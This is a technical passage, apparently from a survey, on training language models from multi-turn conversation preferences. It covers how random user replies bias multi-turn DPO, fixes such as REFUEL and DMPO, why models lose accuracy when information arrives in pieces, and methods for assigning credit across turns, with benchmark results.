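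More data of the same kind does not fix this, because the closing message comes after the reply. Every message the model writes to a curt user is part of an unlucky conversation, so it can be judged fairly only against messages from equally unlucky ones. Opening messages suffer much less, since each one gets helpful replies in some conversations and curt replies in others. For example, the risky opening above might be compared with a safe one that always leads to a value of 0.6, with the model having no choice of words afterwards. The risky opening then wins 60% of comparisons when the reply is helpful and 35% when it is curt, or 47.7% overall. An opening that always led to the risky opening's average value of 0.5 would win 47.5%, so the error is only about 0.2 percentage points.

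### Multi-turn DPO for code execution

When a program runs the model's code, normally only one reply is possible, so that reply's value equals the average and every part of the luck term $L(\tau)$ is zero. Code that draws random numbers or reads a changing web page would make the term nonzero. With a human user, it is almost always nonzero, because the same message can get different replies.

For the deterministic case, Xiong and colleagues use a loss called multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO:

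$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^w\mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^w\mid s_h^w)} - \beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^l\mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^l\mid s_h^l)}\right),$$

averaged over all pairs, with $\theta$ standing for the policy's adjustable parameters. The same formula comes from putting the probability of a whole run into ordinary DPO, since the tool's probabilities are identical under both policies and cancel. That shortcut gives no warning about luck, because the cancellation works equally well for a human user. The longer derivation shows that the formula leads to the best policy only when $L(\tau)=0$.

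In practice, M-DPO is ordinary DPO with the tool's output masked. The team also built M-KTO, a multi-turn version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad. M-KTO pushes the summed log-ratios of good runs above a common baseline and those of bad runs below it. Without a second run from the same prompt, $V_1(x)$ no longer cancels. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that KTO handles this by assuming the normalising term is constant across the prompts in a batch.

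The 2024 experiments used about 60,000 training problems derived from the mathematics datasets GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems from algebra to calculus). Models could write and run Python for up to six rounds. In each of three training iterations, the team sampled 30 attempts per problem and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. The middle column shows results when the loss also counted the tool's output as if the model had written it.

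| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO without masking | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5% / 46.1% | 81.7% / 48.9% | 83.9% / 51.2% |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3% / 46.4% | 79.1% / 48.9% | 81.5% / 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% / 42.7% | 79.8% / 45.1% | 82.3% / 47.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1% / 51.0% | 85.2% / 53.1% | 86.3% / 54.5% |

M-DPO beat its unmasked version in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. A GSM8K score has a standard error of about one point, so the consistency is more convincing than any single gap. M-KTO also beat its unmasked version every time, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Masking probably helps because bad code produces long, strange error messages, and learning to predict them makes a model worse at reasoning.

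Much of the gain came instead from replacing the reference policy with the latest model after each iteration. With the original reference policy throughout, M-DPO raised Gemma-1.1 only to 79.9% and 48.0%. Xiong and colleagues tried $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on the same model, and 0.1 worked best, so a tenfold magnification of luck is realistic. These experiments are a fair test of masking, but they cannot test the loss with random replies because the tool was deterministic.

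### Estimating the luck

The most direct repair is to estimate the luck of each conversation and put it back into the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(\tau_w) - \ell_\theta(\tau_l)\big] + \hat L(\tau_w) - \hat L(\tau_l)\Big).$$

In the example of the curt user, the estimated margin is 1, which already gives a predicted preference of 73%, so training doesn't need to change what the model says. Xiong and colleagues proposed this version, with a value network to estimate $V_h$, but left it for future work.

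The repair gives up much of DPO's simplicity. It needs a second network, which must learn the values of the best policy before training has found that policy. It also needs the average value over all possible replies, including those that never came. A simulated user can answer the same message several times, but a log of real conversations holds one reply per message, so a further network would have to predict the average. Any error is then divided by $\beta$, so with $\beta=0.1$, a margin that is off by 0.1 changes the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of 2.7. Xiong and colleagues accept that the line between such a method and ordinary reinforcement learning becomes blurred.

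They cite Direct Reward Optimisation, the method of Richemond and colleagues, as a similar approach. It learns from single responses with numerical rewards, and trains a policy and a value network together by making this error small:

$$\Big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

The best policy and its true value function give zero error, and no other pair does if the data cover every response the reference policy can give. Richemond and colleagues also bound the effect of an inaccurate value network. If the value is off by 0.05, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the trained policy makes no response more than twice as likely as it was in the data, each response's probability is within a factor of 2.7 of its ideal. On UltraFeedback, with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, the method outperformed KTO. This is decent evidence that a policy and a value network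 can learn together from a fixed dataset. But the method uses one value per prompt and includes no replies from another speaker, so it does not test the harder part of the repair.

Xiong and colleagues prove that an idealised algorithm can learn even when users' replies are random and their probabilities unknown. Under standard assumptions, its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The algorithm estimates both how users respond and what judges like, then solves exactly for the best policy under those estimates. DPO appealed to developers because it avoided this kind of planning.

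### Penalizing whole situations instead of words

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, tried to remove the leftover values altogether by changing the penalty. Their method, DMPO, measures how often a policy reaches each situation and responds in a given way there. This is the occupancy measure,

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h-1}\,P(s_h=s,\,a_h=a\mid\pi),$$

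where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later turns less weight. DMPO charges for the KL divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and that of the reference policy. If each turn earns a reward $r(s,a)$, the formal solution is

$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

There is now a single constant $Z$ for all situations, where the earlier derivation had a separate value for each. It still fails to cancel when one run is longer than the other, because the longer run counts it more often. DMPO therefore divides each run's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights, a step called length normalisation. The probabilities of the replies cancel in the ratio of the two occupancy measures, and the result is the M-DPO loss with a weight on each turn:

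$$\phi(h,H) = \frac{\gamma^{h-1}\big(1-\gamma^{H-h+1}\big)}{1-\gamma^{H}}.$$

Early turns have more weight because they affect the chance of reaching every later situation. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten turns, the first turn has weight 1 and the last about 0.06.

There may be no policy that can produce $d^*$. In the example above, the formula makes the situation after the helpful reply about 22,000 times as common as the one after the curt reply. But the user chooses the reply, and the odds stay even whatever the model does. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) raises the same objection more generally, arguing that the minimiser of such a loss may violate the constraints that tie the frequency of each situation to the actions and replies leading to it. Shi and colleagues concede that, for language agents, no loss can rigorously optimize the objective in general dynamic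 environments, and they offer DMPO as a good approximation.

The new weights do not help with the curt user either. Over two turns, length normalisation multiplies the difference in reward by $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. The closing messages are weighted by the same fraction, so the two cancel and the required log-probability gap is still 10. A small $\gamma$ slows the harmful update, but only by slowing all learning from later turns, including the useful part.

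Shi and colleagues tested DMPO with 7-billion-parameter models on an online-shopping simulation (WebShop) and two text worlds, one for science experiments (ScienceWorld) and one for household tasks (ALFWorld). The preferred runs came from experts. When some of the rejected runs were repetitive or meaningless, Llama 2 earned a higher average reward on WebShop with DMPO than with DPO (0.666 versus 0.641), but a lower one on familiar ALFWorld tasks (0.433 versus 0.474). Mistral's results with the two methods differed by at most 0.022. After the researchers filtered out these runs, DMPO beat a DPO-based method by 0.039 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, and by less than 0.01 on WebShop and on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks.

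DMPO's clearest advantage over DPO was with long rejected runs. These hurt DPO badly but DMPO very little, which supports length normalisation. None of the three environments includes a human user, so the results provide little evidence about luck in conversation.

### Changing what the judge rewards

The equation for $u(\tau)$ also suggests a fix that doesn't change the loss. If judges ignored luck and compared only the quality of the model's decisions, their hidden score would be $u(\tau)$ minus the luck term, and M-DPO would be correct even with random replies. In the example, such a judge would rate the two conversations equally and choose each with probability 1/2.

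*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested a version of this idea in small grid worlds with random outcomes. It compared labels based on total reward with labels based on regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best available. Learning from regret-based labels gave near-optimal behaviour in every grid. With noisy labels based on total reward, learning failed in all ten grids for one of the four reward settings. However, the labels were synthetic, and a judge told to ignore luck will find that hard without knowing what other replies were likely. Comparing continuations from a shared point in a conversation is easier for the judge, since any luck before that point is the same for both.

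### Later versions of multi-turn DPO

Contrastive losses can also go wrong over many turns for other reasons. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared DPO and a related contrastive method with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each run against others from the same prompt. It tested them on moving through a gridworld and sharing control of a racing car. The contrastive methods could make the policy worse when the rejected examples were not valid examples of bad behaviour. They also struggled to recover the different ways of acting that the starting model had learned. Adding an imitation term to GRPO made it more robust in some settings. A conversation rejected only because the other speaker gave a curt reply would be one kind of invalid negative example.

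The newer variants mostly address length and credit assignment, not randomness. *SDPO* (2025) trains agents for simulated social conversations by comparing a selected segment of each conversation. This can remove irrelevant turns, but a segment of several turns still includes random replies from the other speaker. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work in a computer terminal, pairing higher-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones from the same environment. It uses the DMPO loss, including its approximation.

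Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, start from the single-response solution and apply it to whole runs:

$$\pi^*(\tau\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the run. But a run contains the tools' outputs as well as the model's decisions, and the model cannot reweight those outputs. The formula therefore has no luck term. The team does run its tool models at temperature zero, a setting that makes them pick the most likely text each time, which removes much of the randomness. Its agents also use live web search, where results can change.

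Their main addition is to match similar steps in a winning and a losing run and apply a DPO loss to each matched pair, with extra weight on pairs that are hard for the model. On GAIA, a benchmark of tool-using assistant tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.3% after DPO on whole runs and 36.2% with the matched steps added. The extra weighting raised this to 41.7%, compared with 33.1% for a GRPO-based method. These large gains suggest that one comparison per run is too coarse. But matching steps doesn't solve the problem of luck. Matched steps can follow different replies, so their values need not cancel. In the example, the method would match the two closing messages and push their probabilities apart, just as M-DPO does.

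*DRIFT* (2026), which replaces preference pairs with a weighted form of fine-tuning, avoids the issue by having the user always send the same kind of message after a wrong answer, such as a request to try again. The paper gives avoiding random user behaviour as a reason for this choice. The choice is reasonable for mathematics, where the user only has to report an error, but it leaves out most of what people do in conversation.

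None of these variants estimates the luck term. The methods that handle random replies average over them. MTPO does this through its Q-values. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* treats training as a two-player game in which each player tries to raise its winning rate across all the steps of a conversation, and that rate is an average over what users might say.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on fresh conversations also avoids the bias. The bad luck of a curt reply lowers the result of every possible next message by the same amount. Because the probabilities of those messages must add up to one, the resulting updates cancel on average. The luck therefore adds noise to training without changing its target, though the noise can be severe when each update uses only a few conversations. *RTPO* (2026) separates the effect of a turn from the luck before and after it, and argues that comparing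 runs gives a valid signal about a turn only if the runs were in the same state when the model took it.

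## Why should a model train on conversations that it produced itself?

Comparing two continuations from the same point in a conversation removes the effect of luck in the earlier turns, but it still matters who wrote those turns. A common shortcut is to train only on the last responses of stored dialogues, as Rafailov and colleagues did. When the trained model later talks to a user, the earlier responses in its context are its own, and they may differ considerably from the stored ones.

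This is covariate shift, where the inputs a model receives in use are distributed differently from its training inputs, but the right response to each input stays the same. Gao, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) that this shift makes single-turn methods fail in long conversations. They compare it to a known problem in imitation learning, where a program that copies an expert driver never sees how to get back onto the road because the expert never leaves it.

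Small errors can build up quickly. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 5% of turns while the conversation resembles its training data, and on half of turns after its first mistake. A test on stored conversations would show a 5% error rate at turn ten. In live conversations, the model has a 37% chance of having made a mistake before turn ten, which raises its error rate at that turn to about 22%.

### REFUEL

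Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, has the model produce the conversations it trains on. Each round $t$ has four steps:

1. Pick a turn $h$ at random and let the current policy $\pi_t$ talk to the user until that turn. This gives a history $s_h$.
2. Sample two responses, $a_h$ and $a'_h$, from $\pi_t$.
3. Continue both conversations to the end with $\pi_t$, and use a reward model to give the complete conversations scores $u(\tau)$ and $u(\tau')$.
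4. Fit the next policy by making this error small, averaged over many such pairs:

$$\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(a_h\mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(a'_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(a'_h\mid s_h)}\Big] - \big[u(\tau)-u(\tau')\big]\Big)^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is a charge for moving away from the previous round's policy, where earlier formulas used a fixed reference policy. The same rearrangement as for DPO expresses $Q_t$, the Q-value under $\pi_t$, through the best next policy:

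$$Q_t(s_h,a_h) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(a_h\mid s_h)} + \beta\log Z(s_h).$$

Both responses follow the same history, so the normalising sum $Z(s_h)$ is the same for both and cancels in the difference. Random replies later in the conversation cause no problem because this loss, unlike that of multi-turn DPO, includes none of the text written after the two responses.

Nobody can observe a Q-value directly, but the score of one continuation equals the Q-value plus an error that averages zero. The difference between two scores is therefore an unbiased estimate:

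$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\tau)-u(\tau')\mid s_h,a_h,a'_h\big] = Q_t(s_h,a_h)-Q_t(s_h,a'_h).$$

The squared loss then averages out the noise. If $D$ is the random difference in scores and $g$ is the policy's estimate of it, the expected loss is $(g-\mathbb{E}[D])^2+\mathrm{Var}(D)$, and only the first term depends on $g$.

The risky opening from the last section is worth 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the safe opening is worth 0.6. One pair of runs gives a difference of either 0.4 or −0.6, but the average over many pairs is the correct −0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, the best fit multiplies the odds of the risky opening against the safe one by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

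REFUEL needs no value network, which saves memory. However, each comparison at a single turn requires continuing the conversation to its end twice. REFUEL must also reset the conversation to that turn between the two continuations, which is easy when a language model plays the user but much harder with a real person.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected final score, and let $\pi^*$ be any policy to compare with. Gao and colleagues assume that the fitted differences have a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ on the conversations that each round's policy produces. They also require two ratios to be finite:

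$$C_s=\max\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s_h)}{d_h^{\pi_t}(s_h)},\qquad C_a=\max\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(a_h\mid s_h)},$$

where $d_h^{\pi}(s_h)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches history $s_h$ at turn $h$. The maxima cover all turns, histories, responses and rounds. If training starts from a uniformly random policy with a suitable $\beta$, then at least one of the first $T$ policies satisfies

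$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\le O\Big(H\sqrt{1/T}+H\sqrt{C_sC_a\,\epsilon}\Big).$$

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term. The second term remains however long training lasts, because the average error can be small even when errors are large on histories that $\pi^*$ often reaches and the current policy rarely does. The probabilities of the user's replies cancel in $C_s$, but the ratios between the two policies' response probabilities multiply over the turns. If $\pi^*$ is twice as likely as the current policy to give the crucial response at each of ten turns, $C_s$ is at least 512 and $\sqrt{C_sC_a}$ is at least 32. The theorem gives no guarantee relative to a policy that depends on responses the model never gives, which is a coverage problem.

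The experiments started from a trained chat model and ran for only two rounds in the main test, so the theorem explains the design better than the results.

### Separating histories from long-run reward

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared 500 test conversations with those of the original 8B model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. After one round of training with REFUEL, the win rate was 54.6% at turn 1 and 59.4% at turn 5. With DPO trained offline on last turns, the win rate fell from 51.2% to 46.8% between the same turns.

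The 70B model's score fell from 70.4% at turn 1 to 55.4% at turn 5. The small model trained with REFUEL beat it at turns 4 and 5, but the 70B model had the higher average, at 61.2% against 56.6% for the small model after REFUEL's second round.

REFUEL has the model write its own histories and rates each response by the final score. The baselines separate the effects of these two changes. The cleanest comparison uses REBEL, the single-turn method from which REFUEL takes its squared loss. In every case below, the model samples the responses it trains on. Each cell gives the average win rate and the win rate at turn five. REFUEL after one round is at the bottom right.

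| Source of the histories | Training on the last turn | Training on every turn, using the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dialogues | 51.5% / 48.4% | 54.2% / 54.6% |
| The model's own conversations | 54.2% / 57.8% | 56.3% / 59.4% |

On average, each change adds two to three points. By turn five, using the model's own histories adds 9.4 points to last-turn training and 4.8 to training on every turn. A win rate from 500 conversations has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so some of these gaps could be chance. However, using the model's own histories also raised the average in last-turn training with DPO (by 2.0 points) and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method (by 3.7).

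This comparison is confounded because the stored dialogues also contain a different user's messages, whereas in the model's own conversations the user was the same 70B model as in the test. A second experiment removes this difference by taking the user's questions from the dataset in advance. When training used only the last turn, replacing stored histories with the model's own then added only 0.5 to 3.0 points across two datasets and two algorithms. When training used every turn, the gain was 4.2 points on one dataset and 45 on the other, where the version with stored histories collapsed to 34.4%. A model's own earlier turns therefore seem to matter, but the size of the effect varies greatly.

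### How much models lose when information arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do when a user reveals a task gradually. They took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each into pieces, or shards. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. GPT-4o-mini, which simulates the user, then reveals at most one more shard per message.

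The team tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. Scores fell by 39% on average, even though a model could answer at every turn and its best attempt counted. When one prompt listed all the pieces, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Two models showed no clear loss when translating documents that arrived a few sentences at a time, probably because each sentence can be translated almost on its own.

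Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per model and split the loss in performance into two parts. Aptitude, the 90th percentile of the scores, fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. This split is less informative than it looks for the four tasks scored pass or fail, because an instruction that a model solves between two and eight times out of ten gets full aptitude and maximum unreliability. A uniform fall in the success rate from 95% to 60% would therefore look almost entirely like lost reliability. The result does show that models can often still solve the task.

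Laban and colleagues accept that their simulated conversations are not representative and that revealing an instruction one small piece at a time can seem adversarial. They repeated the test on 31 instructions split into between two and eight pieces, and both models tested got lost even with two. They also argue that losses in real conversations are probably larger, because their simulated user always supplies everything needed by the end.

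Some evidence from real questions also supports this. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' question threads, found that scores fell for every model it tested. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. But follow-up questions may be harder, and the benchmark has no version that gives the model everything at once, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

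Newer models still lose performance. Laban's team retested recent models in 2026 and found accuracy drops of up to 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, scored only the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and the much smaller Qwen3-14B lost 0.224. These are absolute differences, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages.

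### Using the single-turn model as a teacher

Several methods from 2026 exploit the fact that the same model does better when it sees the whole task at once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, introduced reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors, or RLSTA, in March. They collect sharded maths conversations and keep those in which the model would have done better with a complete prompt $x_{\text{full}}$. The model then writes eight final answers to each conversation, and GRPO trains it on the reward

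$$R(y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is correct}]+\frac18\left(\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x_{\text{full}},y_{<k})\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

The product is over the answer's tokens and measures how likely the starting model would have been to write the same answer after reading the complete prompt. Because the weight is one eighth, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

RLSTA raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on sharded maths from 63.8% to 85.7%. Ordinary GRPO reached 80.3%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on these conversations and about five points from the anchor. DPO, trained to prefer a correct single-turn answer over the model's own wrong one, barely changed accuracy, at 63.3%. When users corrected wrong numbers instead of adding missing ones, DPO lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 52.2%, while RLSTA raised it to 82.2%. Training only on maths also helped with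 code in most cases, and single-turn accuracy barely changed.

Other methods use self-distillation, in which one copy of a model teaches another. The teacher reads the complete prompt and the student reads the conversation. Training brings the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's, which gives feedback on every token of the final answer. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first train the model to wait or ask when information is missing, then have the student write its earlier turns afresh during distillation. On maths, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their original single-turn performance.

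*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a fixed set of histories from the starting model and samples only new final answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on sharded maths from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its score on complete prompts stayed at 90.2%. *MAIGO* (2026) also trains the middle replies, using a teacher that is given the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) applies self-distillation to conversations in which users revise their decisions.

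All these teachers need a complete version of the task. Researchers have one because they split the full task into parts themselves, but a person planning a holiday may work out what they want only during the conversation. The results are strong for tasks with a fixed goal but are less informative about conversations that help someone choose a goal.

### Is covariate shift the cause?

Covariate shift is a possible but unproven explanation for these losses. A model's own earlier replies could lead it into error regardless of which histories it trained on, so evidence that those replies do harm does not establish covariate shift as the cause.

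Even the size of that harm is uncertain. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to diagnose failed conversations, and it attributed 70–90% of the errors to earlier replies. Li and colleagues tested the effect directly by replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and generating the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that require calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on code, where earlier drafts are often useful.

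These averages combine improvements and declines. On pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since running the model again can change its answer. A transcript full of identical acknowledgements is also unlike normal training data, so the intervention may replace one covariate shift with another.

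RLSTA provides a more direct test, because its histories can come from either the model being trained or a different one. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 57.2% after training on its own histories and 55.3% after training on those from Llama-3.2-3B. Llama averaged 50.0% with its own and 49.8% with Qwen's. If the main problem were that a model is unfamiliar with its own turns, training on its own histories should have helped much more than training on another model's. Both sets contained poor earlier replies, and practice in recovering from those may matter more than which model wrote them.

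That broader kind of covariate shift, in which training includes too few realistic conversations of any origin, remains plausible. ICLR (2026), the machine-learning conference that gave Laban and colleagues' paper an outstanding paper award, pointed to the gap between training data and how people use models. In *TurnWise* (2026), adding multi-turn conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B slowed its decline over successive turns. However, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, found that training a model to keep a short running summary worked better than training it on full histories, even when both models saw the full history at test time. Training on more long conversations may therefore help less than training a model to select which parts of them to keep.

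## How can one verdict on a whole conversation be divided among its turns?

A model that trains on its own conversations still gets only one verdict at the end of each. Credit assignment means working out which turns caused a good or bad final result. Suppose a conversation has ten turns and only the third affects the outcome. On that turn, the model picks one of two responses with equal probability. The first response leads to success 60% of the time and the second 50%, and the remaining variation in outcomes is due to chance.

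A simple reinforcement learning method subtracts the average result, here 0.55, from each conversation's result and applies the difference to every turn. All ten responses get +0.45 after a success and −0.55 after a failure. Over many conversations, the better response at the third turn averages $0.6 \times 0.45 - 0.4 \times 0.55 = +0.05$, the worse one averages −0.05, and the other nine turns average zero. But in any single conversation, every turn gets about half a point in one direction or the other, ten times the signal at the third turn. Averaging shrinks this noise to the size of the signal only after about 100 conversations with each response.

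### The price of branching

The most direct remedy is to go back to the third turn, try each response many times and play every conversation to its end. The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of completed conversations needed per response:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.1^2} \approx 385.$$

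The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing two responses takes 770 conversations. If nobody knows which turn matters, testing one pair of responses at each of the ten turns takes 7,700. Smaller differences take far more conversations to detect, with about 1,560 per response needed to distinguish 55% from 50%.

These numbers make human labels for individual choices impractical. At five minutes per conversation, 770 verdicts take about 64 hours of reading. Comparisons don't reduce the work. A judge who flips a coin when two results match will prefer the better response's conversation 55% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 780 pairs. Letting the judge declare a tie halves this to about 390 pairs.

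Automatic branching also takes substantial resources. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* that estimating step rewards from extra continuations takes 8 to 10 times as many samples. They cite labelling steps by hand as the alternative, which took 800,000 labels for mathematics problems.

Training doesn't need certainty about each choice, however. REFUEL uses a single pair of continuations per history and relies on the network averaging over similar situations. The methods below avoid branching altogether by getting information about a turn from another source, and each needs an assumption to do so. Most of the evidence that they work comes from tasks with a checkable result, such as code that passes its tests. In open conversation, nobody can check whether a particular turn was right, and the final verdict is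 itself a matter of opinion.

### Learning the value of each turn

One source of evidence is a critic, a network used only during training that predicts how well a conversation will end. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, trained a critic on whole turns, using one network for the value of a response, $Q$, and another for the value of a situation, $V$. The two networks make these errors small:

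$$\big(Q(s_h,a_h) - r_h - \gamma V(s_{h+1})\big)^2, \qquad \big(V(s_h) - Q(s_h,a)\big)^2 \;\text{ with } a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s_h).$$

Here $r_h$ is any reward that arrives at turn $h$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The first error ties a response's value to the situation it leads to, and the second ties a situation's value to the responses the current policy would give there. Repeated updates carry the final result backwards one turn at a time. The policy is then trained at each turn on the advantage $Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_h)$. In the ten-turn example, a perfect critic would give an advantage of ±0.05 at the third turn and zero at every other turn. A lucky reply would not distort this, because $Q$ averages over the replies that could follow.

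ArCHer can also reuse old conversations, which PPO discards after each update. In a game of Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, a GPT-2 model of about 100 million parameters needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach an average score of −17 with ArCHer, and more than 100,000 with PPO. The worst possible score is −20, so this hundredfold reduction was measured early in learning, when the model still played badly.

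The critic has to predict well in conversations unlike those it trained on, and later teams disagree about whether it does. The evidence that it does has grown with longer tasks. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a median of 89.5% of the variation in a search agent's critic estimates within a run lay between turns, not between the tokens of one turn. Those estimates may be wrong, but the result suggests that the turn is a sensible unit. Their method computes credit for each turn and then adjusts it token by token. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% with this method, 40.9% with PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. The score was 41.8% when every token in a turn received the same credit, so most of the gain depended on the finer division within turns.

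A learned value function can also be used in open conversation because it needs only a final score, which a preference model can supply. MTPO already uses a value network to estimate its preference-based Q-function. But neither ArCHer nor the 2026 method has been tried on human verdicts, and a critic trained on a judge's verdicts would also learn the judge's biases.

### Giving the critic the answer

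A critic can judge a turn more easily if it can read the solution. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *ColBench*, a benchmark in which a model writes a Python function from an incomplete description. The model can question a simulated colleague for up to ten rounds, and ten hidden unit tests determine whether it succeeded. The colleague and the critic have the reference code, but the model being trained does not.

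SWEET-RL first trains the critic on pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a better final result than the other. With $c$ standing for the reference code and $y_1,\ldots,y_L$ for the tokens of a turn, the critic's score for the turn is

$$A_\theta(s_h,a_h,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_h,y_{<k},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid s_h,y_{<k},c)}.$$

A Bradley-Terry loss trains the critic to give the better conversation a higher total score across its turns. The method then samples 16 candidate messages at each turn, ranks them with the critic, and applies DPO to pairs drawn from the top and bottom halves.

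Llama-3.1-8B solved 22.4% of the programming tasks before training, 34.4% after multi-turn DPO and 40.4% after SWEET-RL, which matched GPT-4o. When SWEET-RL's critic could not see the reference code, which is hidden from the model, the trained model solved only 31.2%. SWEET-RL's whole advantage over multi-turn DPO therefore depended on giving the critic that code.

The proof behind the first stage assumes that once the reference code is fixed, each message can receive only one reply. If replies vary, the luck term becomes a problem again, as it is in multi-turn DPO. Knowing the colleague's goal removes only some of the randomness in the replies.

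The second stage has a different weakness. In the football example, a critic with access to the user's intended meaning ranks the soccer answer first, the clarifying question second and the American football answer last when the user means soccer. When the user means American football, the two answers swap places. Across both cases, the question beats the soccer answer half the time, so the rankings don't favor asking, although asking succeeds 90% of the time and guessing 50%. Zhou and colleagues prove that credit from a better-informed critic is unbiased, but the proof applies to updates weighted by the size of the advantage, and ranking discards that size. The problem probably doesn't show up on ColBench because a model can seldom guess all the missing details of a function.

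Open conversations, such as a request for advice about a difficult colleague, usually have no reference solution. The method could instead use what the user says later, or how the conversation ends, as hidden information, but the experiments used only reference code and reference web pages.

### Comparing runs that reach the same situation

Agents often return to the same place. Several attempts at one shopping task will pass through the same page of search results, and an agent that clicks the wrong product may go back to it. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats as free branches. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

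1. Run the same task several times from the same starting point, and compare each run's total reward with the group's average, as GRPO does.
2. Find every environment state that occurs more than once, within a run or across runs, and collect the actions taken there.
3. Give each action the discounted reward that followed it, $R_h = \sum_{k\ge h}\gamma^{k-h}r_k$, and subtract the average for that state.
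4. Add this step-level credit to the run-level credit.

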